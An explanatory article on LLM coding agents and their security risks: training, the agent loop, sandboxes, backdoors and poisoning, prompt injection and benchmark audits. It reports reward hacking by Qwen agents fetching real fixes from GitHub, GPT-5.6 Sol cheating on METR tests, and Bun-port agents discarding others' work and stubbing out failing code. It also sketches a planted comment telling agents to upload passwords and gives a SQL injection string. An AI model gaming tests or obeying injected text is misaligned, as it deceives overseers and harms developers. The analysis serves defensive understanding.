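# Code agents built on large language models and the security risks of automating software development

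## How a code model becomes a coding agent

A coding agent is software that does programming work, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, from instructions in ordinary language. It combines a code model with a harness. The code model is a large language model trained to read and write program code. The harness is a conventional program that supplies the model's input and carries out the actions named in its output. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses. The model produces only text, and the harness turns some of that text into edited files and running commands, so the agent's security depends on both what the model writes and what the harness does with it.

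### Training the model

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)),

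where x_t is the token at position t. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the token that really came next. With enough program code in the text, the model picks up syntax, common libraries and the habits of the people who wrote the code.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives a fairly complete account of the process. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights, run them and train them further. The team started with a general language model and continued its training on trillions of tokens, including code in 370 programming languages from GitHub, a site that hosts many open-source projects. About 600 billion tokens came as whole repositories, or complete projects, so that the model could learn how files depend on one another. The team also turned pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, into exercises that pair a description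 of a problem with the old code and the edit that solved it. Other exercises had the model restore a passage missing from the middle of a file. The model needs this skill to complete code in an editor when the programmer's cursor is in the middle of a function.

People can't read a corpus of that size, and the training objective is the same for bad code as for good.

After pretraining, a model continues text well but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Developers correct this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For an agent, an example can be the full record of a job: the request, each action, the result of each action and the closing message. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually compute the loss only on the model's own turns. Files and command output serve as context. The model therefore learns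 to produce a particular next action from everything before it. An attacker can use the same process to teach it a harmful action.

Fine-tuning also has to teach the model the exact format in which each harness expects an action. The Qwen Team tested ten models on the formats of five harnesses, and GLM-4.7 scored 100% on one format and 0% on another. The team's own model, which had seen many formats in training, averaged 92.7%.

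Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Code suits this method because tests can do the scoring. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an open-weight model on 1,700 tasks, 1,000 of them in code repositories. Each repository task had hidden "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail until someone solves the problem, and "pass-to-pass" tests, which check that existing behaviour still works. The KwaiKAT Team (2026), in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, use the same two kinds of test. The reward in Mehta and colleagues' work is

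r = (target checks passed) / (all target checks), or 0 if any pass-to-pass test fails.

Suppose a task has ten target checks and the model makes four attempts. One passes all ten, one passes eight, one passes all ten but breaks an existing feature, and one passes none. The rewards are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0. For reinforcement learning, Syros and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm that subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Here that gives about 1.21, 0.77, −0.99 and −0.99. Training then raises the probability of the first two attempts and lowers that of the others.

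The reward covers only what the tests check, so a solution with a security hole that no test probes still gets the full reward. The Qwen Team did include tasks in writing secure code and repairing vulnerabilities, with checks on both function and security. The team also found that its agents learned to get the reward without doing the work. It had removed the links through which an agent could look up the real fix, but the agents reconnected the project to GitHub and fetched the fix from there. The team then had to block every tool call that combined a repository link with a network command.

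### The agent loop

The harness gives the model a list of tools, each a named operation with a fixed set of arguments. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex's shell tool, which takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. A tool call is structured output that names one of these tools and fills in its arguments.

Everything the model has before it at one step is the context. In Codex the starting context holds general instructions, the tool definitions, a description of the agent's permissions, any project instructions, the current directory and the user's request. From there the agent runs in a loop, for which Syros and colleagues give a compact notation. At step k,

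a_k = f_θ(c_k)

o_k = E(a_k)

c_(k+1) = c_k ⊕ (a_k, o_k).

The model f_θ maps the context c_k to an action a_k. If the action is a tool call, the harness's executor, E, runs it and returns an observation o_k, such as the text of a file or an error message. The harness then appends the action and the observation to the context (written ⊕) and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message to the user instead of a tool call.

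Codex sends the accumulated history with every request, as Bolin explains, so a sentence from a file the agent opened at step 3 is still in the model's input at step 40. When a session approaches the model's maximum context length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, detailed instructions from early in the session can get lost at that point.

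Codex also labels each item in the context with a role that indicates its priority, with system instructions above the user's messages. But the labels and contents reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so the model has to learn in training to follow the order of priority, and it may not always follow it.

The loop usually runs on the developer's own machine, and the harness usually has the developer's privileges. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command that the user could, including version control and package managers. Harnesses require approval for some of these actions. Claude Code can ask the user before it edits files or runs most commands, or it can have a second model review these actions instead. Approving a command does not reduce its privileges. Anthropic notes that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can.

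A sandbox reduces those rights by isolating a program and limiting which files, networks and credentials it can reach. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it covers only shell commands, according to Anthropic's sandbox documentation. Codex starts inside a sandbox enforced by the operating system, typically confined to the current project and with network access off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Bolin points out that this sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

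### One bug fix, step by step

In this invented example, a small online shop has a page where staff search for customers by name, and the search crashes for anyone called O'Brien. A developer asks the agent to fix the crash and make the tests pass. The sequence below follows the one Anthropic gives for repairing failing tests.

| Step | What the model has just read | Its action | What the harness does and returns |
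|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request, the instructions and the list of tools | Run the test suite | Runs 42 tests; 41 pass, and one stops with a database error near "Brien" |
| 2 | The error, with the name of the function that failed | Search the project for that function | Searches the files and returns three places, one of them the definition |
| 3 | The list of places | Open the file with the definition | Returns the text of the file |
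| 4 | The function, which builds a database query by joining pieces of text | Replace the faulty lines | Writes the new lines to disk and confirms the edit |
| 5 | The confirmation | Run the test suite again | Runs 42 tests; all pass |
| 6 | The test results | Write a message that explains the fix | Shows the message and ends the loop |

The developer typed one sentence, and the harness executed five tool calls in response. The model chose each one. Steps 2 and 3 only looked at files, but step 4 changed the program, and steps 1 and 5 ran the project's own code on the developer's machine. The harness can check whether a tool call has the right form and falls within its permissions, but not whether the edit in step 4 is good.

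That matters here, because more than one edit passes the tests. The faulty function built its query by putting the customer's name between single quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'O'Brien'`

The database reads the apostrophe in O'Brien as the end of the name and can't parse the rest. One repair is to put the name in double quotation marks, which some databases accept. The search for O'Brien then works and the tests pass, but users can still change the meaning of the query, which is more serious than a crash. If someone types `x" OR "a"="a` into the search box, the query selects every row where the name is x *or* "a" equals "a". The second condition is always true, so the page returns every customer in the database.

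This is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language of database queries. The proper fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name to the database separately, so nothing in the name can act as part of the command.

SQL injection has the number CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software flaw maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Security researchers use these numbers to specify which flaw they mean. For example, *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) studies CWE-89 and four other flaws: poor checking of input (CWE-20), access to files outside the intended folder (CWE-22), injection of operating-system commands (CWE-78) and injection of scripts into web pages (CWE-79).

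### Completion, chat, edit and agent modes

The shop's developer used the code model in agent mode, one of four modes that Tran and colleagues distinguish. The same model can also work in the other three, which are narrower.

In completion mode, or autocomplete, the model receives the code around the cursor and suggests what comes next. The programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. In chat mode, which GitHub's assistant Copilot calls "ask mode", the model answers questions, sometimes with code that the programmer can copy. In edit mode, the programmer describes a change to a particular piece of code and the model rewrites it. GitHub's *Copilot ask, edit, and agent modes* explains that this mode suits small improvements that should leave the rest of a system unchanged. In agent mode, the model also chooses the files, runs commands and keeps revising until the task is complete. Some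 products add a planning mode between chat and agent. Microsoft's *Understand AI agents* describes a planning agent that researches the project with read-only tools and proposes a plan before any code changes.

The main security difference between the modes is how much happens before a person looks. A bad completion does nothing until a programmer accepts it and someone runs the program, but an agent may run a bad command before anyone reads it. Any of the four modes could produce the bad repair to the shop's search, but in completion mode that one line would at least have been on the programmer's screen.

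Tran and colleagues, drawing on 2024 research, write that senior engineers prefer completion and edit modes for the control they offer, and that novices are the ones who benefit from agent mode. Those habits have probably changed since.

### Poisoning, backdoors and how researchers count them

If the model picks the bad repair without an attacker's influence, that is an ordinary error. An attacker would want to cause that error deliberately, and preferably only when it is useful to them.

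One way to do this is poisoning, in which the attacker places chosen examples in the training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. The poison rate is the number of poisoned examples relative to a stated body of training data, so it depends on which body is used. Syros and colleagues count relative to the clean data, so adding 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones gives a rate of 10%. Relative to the final mixture, the rate would be about 9%.

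A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that stays dormant until a particular cue, the trigger, appears. The trigger can be a fixed word in a file or something less conspicuous. Tran and colleagues used the formatting style of the developer's own code, so the attacker doesn't need to insert anything at the time of use. The payload is what the triggered model does for the attacker. It may be a flaw in the code the model writes, such as the shop's SQL injection, or a harmful tool call, which the harness handles like any other because it is well formed.

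A successful backdoor has to meet two conditions, which Syros and colleagues write as

f(x; θ*) ≈ f(x; θ_0)

f(τ(x); θ*) = π(y).

θ_0 stands for the weights before the attack and θ* for the weights after it; x is an ordinary context, τ(x) is the same context with the trigger in it, y is the normal response, and π(y) is that response with the payload. The first line requires the altered model to behave about as it did before when there is no trigger, and the second requires it to deliver the payload when there is one. A backdoored model might write the parameterised query in nearly every project and the injectable one only in files that carry the trigger. The first condition makes the backdoor hard for a defender to detect, because ordinary use and performance tests rarely contain the trigger and so mostly exercise the behaviour that the attacker left intact.

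Researchers measure the two conditions with two rates:

attack success rate = (trials with the trigger in which the attacker's aim is reached) / (all trials with the trigger)

false-trigger rate = (trials without the trigger in which the payload appears) / (all trials without the trigger).

If a laboratory runs 200 trials with the trigger and the attack succeeds in 170, the attack success rate is 170/200, or 85%. If it also runs 500 trials without the trigger and the payload appears in 5, the false-trigger rate is 5/500, or 1%. Both rates are necessary because a model that wrote the flaw in 85% of all trials, with or without the trigger, would have the same attack success rate. It would simply be a bad model, and its users would find out quickly. Even a 1% false-trigger rate is a risk for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, since the payload would appear about 100 times in 10,000 ordinary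 sessions.

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies define success differently. Syros and colleagues formally count a trial as a success once the model produces the payload call and the harness admits it, but in their experiments they also require the call to have its intended effect. If the model in the example had issued the harmful call in 180 of 200 trials and 10 of those calls had failed, the success rate would be 90% by the looser definition and 85% by the stricter one. For Tran and colleagues, the payload is vulnerable code, and their formal definition of success relies on a detector that recognises the flaw, so the rate depends partly on how good the detector is.

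Even if the payload never appears in 100 independent trials without the trigger, the true false-trigger rate could still be close to 3%, since a model with that rate would produce no payload in 100 trials about one time in twenty.

### A compromised model and a deceived one

A model is compromised when an attacker has altered its weights, files or served outputs, whether through the training data, the published files or the service that hosts it. An attacker can also deceive an uncompromised model into acting on their behalf, usually through prompt injection, which Anthropic defines as inserting malicious text to try to override or manipulate an assistant's instructions. Prompt injection works because files and web pages enter the same context as the user's request.

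Both attacks could happen in step 3 of the shop example, when the agent opens the file. Suppose the file contains a comment telling coding agents to upload the project's passwords before making any edit. If a sound model obeys, it has been fooled by text that a human reader would recognise as an instruction. Now suppose the file contains no instruction, only a formatting pattern that serves as a trigger, and the model still uploads the passwords. In this case, the attacker put the link between the formatting and the upload into the model's weights long before the developer opened the project.

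The attacker who plants the comment needs no access to the model but has to get readable instructions into its input while it works. The attacker Syros and colleagues consider controls the fine-tuning and publishes the model, but has no control after that, including over who downloads it or which harness they run it in.

The remedies also differ. Deleting the comment ends the prompt injection, but a compromised model has to be replaced because it stays compromised after one trigger is deleted. An investigator could give the same context to a second model from a trusted source. If the harmful action disappeared, that would be evidence that the first model is compromised, but not proof, because uncompromised models also differ in how susceptible they are to injected text.

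Replacing the model is easy. Bolin notes that Codex can send its requests to any service that supports the right interface. Microsoft's *Build with AI in VS Code* lists the harness and the model as separate choices, and the model can run on the user's own computer. A developer can therefore run a well-known harness with a model from a publisher they know nothing about. The harness will execute that model's tool calls with whatever privileges the harness already has.

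## The tasks given to coding agents and the access each needs

The damage a compromised model could do depends on the job the developer gives it. A model that suggests the next line of a function can't change anything by itself, but an agent that releases new versions of a program needs credentials for the company's servers. Credentials are the passwords, tokens and cryptographic keys that let a program act on someone's behalf.

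### Eight tasks in order of authority

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of autonomy by what an agent may do without permission and what a person must still approve. The levels range from autocomplete to agents that start maintenance work on their own while people approve only the governing policies.

According to Jha and colleagues, two changes between levels matter most for security. The first is when an agent starts running commands instead of only proposing edits, since a flaw can then affect the developer's machine or a build server. The second is when people stop approving each step and review only the finished result, since a flaw can then reach shared systems before anyone checks it. The levels describe how people use an agent, so the same product can work at a low level on one job and a high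 level on the next.

The table below lists eight common tasks. For many, agents work on a branch, a parallel version of the project, and then open a pull request to merge it into the main version. A dependency is a package of outside software that the project uses. A pipeline is an automatic sequence of steps that builds, tests and releases the program.

| Task | Reads | Writes | Runs | Credentials it needs | Who sees the result before it takes effect | Worst a hostile model could do |
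|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a function | Code around the cursor | A suggestion on the screen | Nothing | None for the project | The programmer, for every suggestion | Suggest a subtle flaw that the programmer accepts |
| Edit across files | The project | Several files | Nothing | None for the project | The programmer, as a list of changed lines | Spread a flaw over several files so that each change looks harmless |
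| Resolve an issue | The problem report, the project, test output | Source files on a branch | Tests and other shell commands | Permission to push a branch, if it works remotely | The user may approve commands; a reviewer reads the finished change | Run a harmful command before anyone reads the code |
| Write tests | The code and its existing tests | Test files | The test suite | Often a password for a test database | A reviewer, after the tests have run | Leave out the test that would expose a flaw |
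| Review and merge pull requests | The proposed change, the discussion, test results | Comments and the main version | Sometimes the tests | An account with the right to merge | Nobody, if the agent may merge alone | Merge an attacker's change into the code that everyone builds on |
| Install dependencies | The dependency list and a public package registry | The list and the installed packages | Installation scripts from outsiders | Network access, sometimes a key to a private registry | Often nobody until the installation is over | Install a malicious package that also reaches the program's users |
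| Migrate a codebase | The whole project | Nearly every file | The compiler and all tests, for days | Write access to the repository | People read samples, and tests check the rest | Hide a flaw among a very large number of new lines |
| Run build and deployment pipelines | Source code, settings, logs | Pipeline settings, the finished program, live servers | Build scripts and release commands | Signing keys and access to live systems | Nobody, unless a person must approve the release | Send altered software to every user, or steal or destroy live data |

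The credentials column lists the minimum each task needs, but agents often have more. To fix the search page in the earlier shop example, an agent needs the project folder and a test database. If it runs without a sandbox on the laptop of a developer who also maintains the live shop, it can also read the keys to the live server. The worst case for the bug fix is then the one in the last row.

Running an agent on a separate computer keeps its commands away from the developer's own files, although it still executes them with nobody watching. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the agent that GitHub introduced on 19 May 2025, which starts work when a developer assigns it an issue. It runs on a virtual machine in the cloud, where it edits the code, runs the tests and puts its changes in a draft pull request. A person can then ask for revisions or merge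 the changes.

Writing tests is more sensitive than it looks, because the team uses the tests to judge later work. In the shop example, a careful tester would search for O'Brien and then for the text that makes the bad query return every customer, and check that the second search returns no customers. A hostile model could leave that test out, and a reviewer is much less likely to notice a missing test than a wrong one.

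Many package managers run scripts from a package while installing it, with the privileges of whoever ran the install command. These scripts have already run by the time a reviewer sees the change, which may appear as only one new line in the dependency list.

### How much work developers hand over

Coding agents spread quickly after they appeared in the first half of 2025. They often leave traces in a project's history, for example by listing themselves as co-author of a commit (a recorded set of changes). *Agentic Much?* (2026) uses such traces to estimate that 22.20–28.66% of 128,018 projects on GitHub had adopted an agent by 21 February 2026. The paper's January version estimated 15.85–22.60% for about the same number of projects. These figures are shares of projects and don't measure how much of the code the agents wrote.

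The best evidence on how AI coding tools affect output comes from a paper by Demirer and colleagues dated 27 May 2026. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal usage data for more than 100,000 developers, matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, and compared what the two produced afterwards. The figures below are the cumulative effects of adopting autocomplete, an agent that works alongside the developer, and an agent that works alone.

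| Output | Size after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So developers wrote vastly more code and released about 30% more software. To explain the gap, Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with further effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor A and everything else stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

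G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and σ measures how easily extra output can replace the effort that the next stage needs. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, for illustration, twice as much code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by about 26%. Even unlimited code could not raise output by more than 26%, because someone still has to review the code and fit it together.

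These estimates may be too high, because developers choose when to adopt the tools and may do so just as they are about to get busier. Demirer and colleagues tested for this in several ways, including a comparison with tools that don't use AI, and found no sign that adopters' output was already growing faster than that of other developers. Still, their estimates are far above the 15–50% gains typical of earlier research, and their paper cites a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which agents made experienced developers 19% slower. The finding that gains shrink from one stage to the next seems more reliable than the 180% rise in commits, since a burst of activity among adopters would tend to inflate every stage.

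The figures at the top of the table are worrying for security. If lines of code grow 17.3 times and pull requests 2.5 times, the average pull request becomes about seven times as long. A reviewer who used to read 100 changed lines would now have to read about 700, and some reviewers presumably don't read them all.

### Porting Bun to Rust

The port of Bun to the Rust programming language shows how large a task one developer can give to coding agents. Bun runs and packages JavaScript code. It has over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs, but rewriting 535,496 lines by hand did not seem feasible.

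In May 2026, Sumner had coding agents rewrite Bun in Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail, but Sumner is not a neutral source. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5.

Sumner began with a written guide for translating Zig into Rust and a trial on three files, then extended the process to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Another agent applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He thinks that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

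The agents could write to the whole project, record and upload their changes, and run the compiler and tests. Two minutes into the full run, some of them used version-control commands that set aside or discarded other agents' unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later he asked for code that compiled, and the agents replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. Some of Bun's tests start thousands of processes or write gigabytes to disk, so he used the operating system to limit memory and processor use instead of relying on instructions. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

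The change averaged 64 new lines a minute, day and night, for 11 days, which was too much for anyone to read properly. Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original, but he spent most of his time watching the agents' output and correcting the process when it went wrong. To check the rest of the code, he relied on the reviewing agents and on Bun's existing test suite, which on one Linux system had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million separate checks. He merged the port once every test passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests had run.

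The port went well overall, but Sumner counts 19 known regressions, or things that worked before the port and broke after it. He says the team has fixed them all. One came from an assertion, a check that a condition holds, which looked almost the same in both languages. The code inside it also registered a file for live reloading. Zig always runs the code inside an `assert`, but Rust leaves out everything inside a `debug_assert!` from release builds, so the feature worked in development and failed for some users. No reviewing agent or test had caught it.

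Claude Code has used the Rust version since a release on 17 June 2026. Willison (2026) checked this independently and found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy.

Nothing suggests that the model was compromised, but a compromised model would have had a good chance of adding malicious code undetected. The agents that wrote the code and those that reviewed it ran the same model, so a backdoor in the model could have affected both. The tests checked that the program behaved as it had before, so they could have missed a hidden addition that left the old behaviour unchanged. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review, but with another Anthropic tool. It also began feeding generated inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock. That check is more independent of the model, but it mainly finds crashes and memory errors. Because Claude Code runs on Bun, a flaw in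 the port would have ended up in the software that runs a great many other coding agents.

### How long a task an agent can finish

One successful port under an expert's supervision doesn't show what agents can do in general. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has made the best-known attempt to measure this. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

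Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. It rose to about 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The later numbers are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To place a model accurately, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes that set as nearly saturated. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, at 16 hours or more. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's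 new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. One more success on those five tasks changes the success rate for them by 20 percentage points.

Cheating made the figures even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon came to 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such attempts. METR considers neither figure reliable. The Qwen Team's agents had also cheated in training by fetching real fixes from GitHub.

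METR has since widened its methods. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five separate tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a larger update published on 20 November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

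A model with a 12-hour time horizon fails about half of the 12-hour tasks in METR's set. Those tasks are also more self-contained than most office work, and their results are easier to check.

### Why two standard benchmarks stopped being useful

For most of 2024 and 2025, AI companies reported progress in coding with the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects written in Python. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

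In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created the Verified set, advised other companies to stop using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, usually because the tests required details missing from the bug report. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that gave the function another name failed.

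That 59.4% is a share of only the problems OpenAI audited, which were the hard ones. It equals 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If those 82 were impossible, a model without inside knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

The projects in SWE-bench Verified are public, though, so the bugs and their fixes had entered the models' training data. OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce fixes or problem descriptions for some tasks, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required an option described in the project's later release notes, which GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench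 Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while a separate review by engineers put the figure at 34.1%.

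A model that solved every sound task and no others would score between 66% and 73%, depending on which review is right, so at least 7 points of the 80.3% must have come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Some of these tasks have tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Copying also explains part of the problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after it found models taking solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

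OpenAI sells models and has an interest in how people measure them, but a separate audit supports its finding. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the audit, which covered the whole set and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

Better tests of this kind would still not measure security. Both benchmarks score a change by whether it passes the tests, and METR's time horizon depends on whether the model completes the task. The shop's injectable query would still pass, and a backdoored model could match a clean one's score.

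## Security failures with no attacker involved

A model that nobody has tampered with still writes vulnerable code, suggests software packages that don't exist and sometimes acts outside its task. Anyone checking a model for tampering needs to know how often untampered models make these mistakes, because a single flaw is weak evidence of tampering if they make it too.

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor that makes it write an injectable query in 85% of the projects that carry the trigger, and that sound models write one in 10% of projects anyway. A developer whose project carries the trigger finds such a query. The probability that the model has the backdoor is then

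(0.85 × 0.001) / (0.85 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.999) ≈ 0.8%.

If sound models made this mistake in only 0.1% of projects, the same discovery would put the probability at 46%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how strongly the probability depends on the error rate of sound models.

### Why training leaves security out

Jha and colleagues attribute insecure code mainly to training, which rewards code that runs and does what the user literally asked for. Users rarely spell out their security requirements, so models often leave out a necessary control, such as a check on who may see a record, or include it with weak settings.

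In the shop example, the parameterised query and the injectable one would both earn the full reward of 1. Suppose that in a group of four attempts, two use the safe query, one uses the injectable query and one fails. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Group relative policy optimisation converts these to about 0.58 for each passing attempt and −1.73 for the failed one, so training reinforces the injectable query as much as the safe one. If all four attempts pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

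Which repair the model tends to generate depends on its pretraining code, its fine-tuning examples and any security tasks its developers added, as the Qwen Team did. More functional tests wouldn't help much, because each one checks a few chosen inputs, while a security requirement has to hold for every input an attacker might try.

Jha and colleagues cite research on generated infrastructure files, which set up servers and networks. More than 90% of the files could be deployed, but fewer than 10% met the security requirements.

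### How much a security instruction helps

An obvious remedy is to ask for secure code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The experiment used 100 specifications for web applications, from a page that greets a visitor by name to platforms with several user roles. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each built every application twice. The first prompt contained only the specification and a request for a runnable application. The second added a fixed paragraph of security requirements, including parameterised queries, strong password hashing, access control, secure cookies and no passwords in the code.

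Several scanners then examined the 400 applications. Some searched the source code for risky patterns, some checked the applications' packages against databases of known vulnerabilities, and others sent requests to the running applications. Andročec set aside 832 probable false alarms, which left 6,721 findings.

| Measure | Without the security paragraph | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
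| Findings per application, Codex | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code, total | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about dependencies, total | 198 | 344 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |

After adjusting for the tool, the programming language and the complexity of the application, Andročec estimates that the paragraph reduced findings by 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of 29–40%. Most of the reduction was in fairly simple problems, such as missing security headers and badly configured cookies. The reduction also seemed smaller in complex applications, at 26–30% against about 40% in simple ones, but the data don't firmly establish that difference.

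The extra dependency warnings appeared because the agents treated security requirements as features to build. Twenty of the Node.js specifications described applications with no user accounts, and Andročec could compare 38 pairs of applications built from them. With the security paragraph, 36 of the 38 included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 without it. More packages meant more known vulnerabilities, but the number of warnings per package did not rise.

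Three packages, used for sessions, password hashing and database access, accounted for all 220 high-severity warnings that came only from newly added packages. The 67 applications that used at least one of the three averaged 5.1 high-severity dependency warnings, while the twelve that used alternatives without the vulnerable build tools had none. Andročec noticed this pattern only after looking at the results, and twelve applications is a small group, but naming the libraries in the prompt seems worth trying.

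Andročec did not check whether anyone could exploit the findings, so none of these figures is a count of confirmed vulnerabilities. The scanners also had large gaps in coverage. No tool checked the dependencies of PHP applications, and the dedicated PHP code scanner produced only four findings across 60 applications. The Python dependency scanner gave no severity ratings, so none of its 676 warnings could count as high severity.

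Broken access control is hard for any general scanner to detect. If an online shop lets every logged-in customer open every other customer's orders, the code may look normal, because only the shop's own rules determine who should see an order. In an audit of 200 AI-built applications that Jha and colleagues cite, more than 90% had at least one vulnerability, and broken access control was the largest category.

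A security instruction is also most likely to work when the agent is building a new application, because the agent chooses all the defaults. Andročec contrasts this with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests in existing open-source projects. Only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure, and hints about the likely vulnerability did not solve the problem. In another benchmark, BaxBench, models write complete server programs from one prompt. About half of the working programs were exploitable, and a general security reminder helped reasoning models but not others. A team that adds code to an old project therefore shouldn't count on a 35% improvement.

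### Flaws in repeated runs and real pull requests

Andročec generated each application once per tool and prompt, but an agent can write safe code on one run and a flaw on the next. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose running each task several times and counting a run as successful only if the code passes both its tests and a security scan. They score the results with a standard formula for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds,

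pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where n is the number of independent runs, c is the number of successful runs, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Most of the experiments used simulated agents, but one used live models. Three agents each attempted ten small tasks eight times, producing 240 programs. Two of the agents were the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, under different names, and the third was GPT-4o. Five of the tasks lent themselves to unsafe solutions, such as running whatever text a user supplied. The agents scored 1.000, 0.988 and 0.793 both with and without the security scan.

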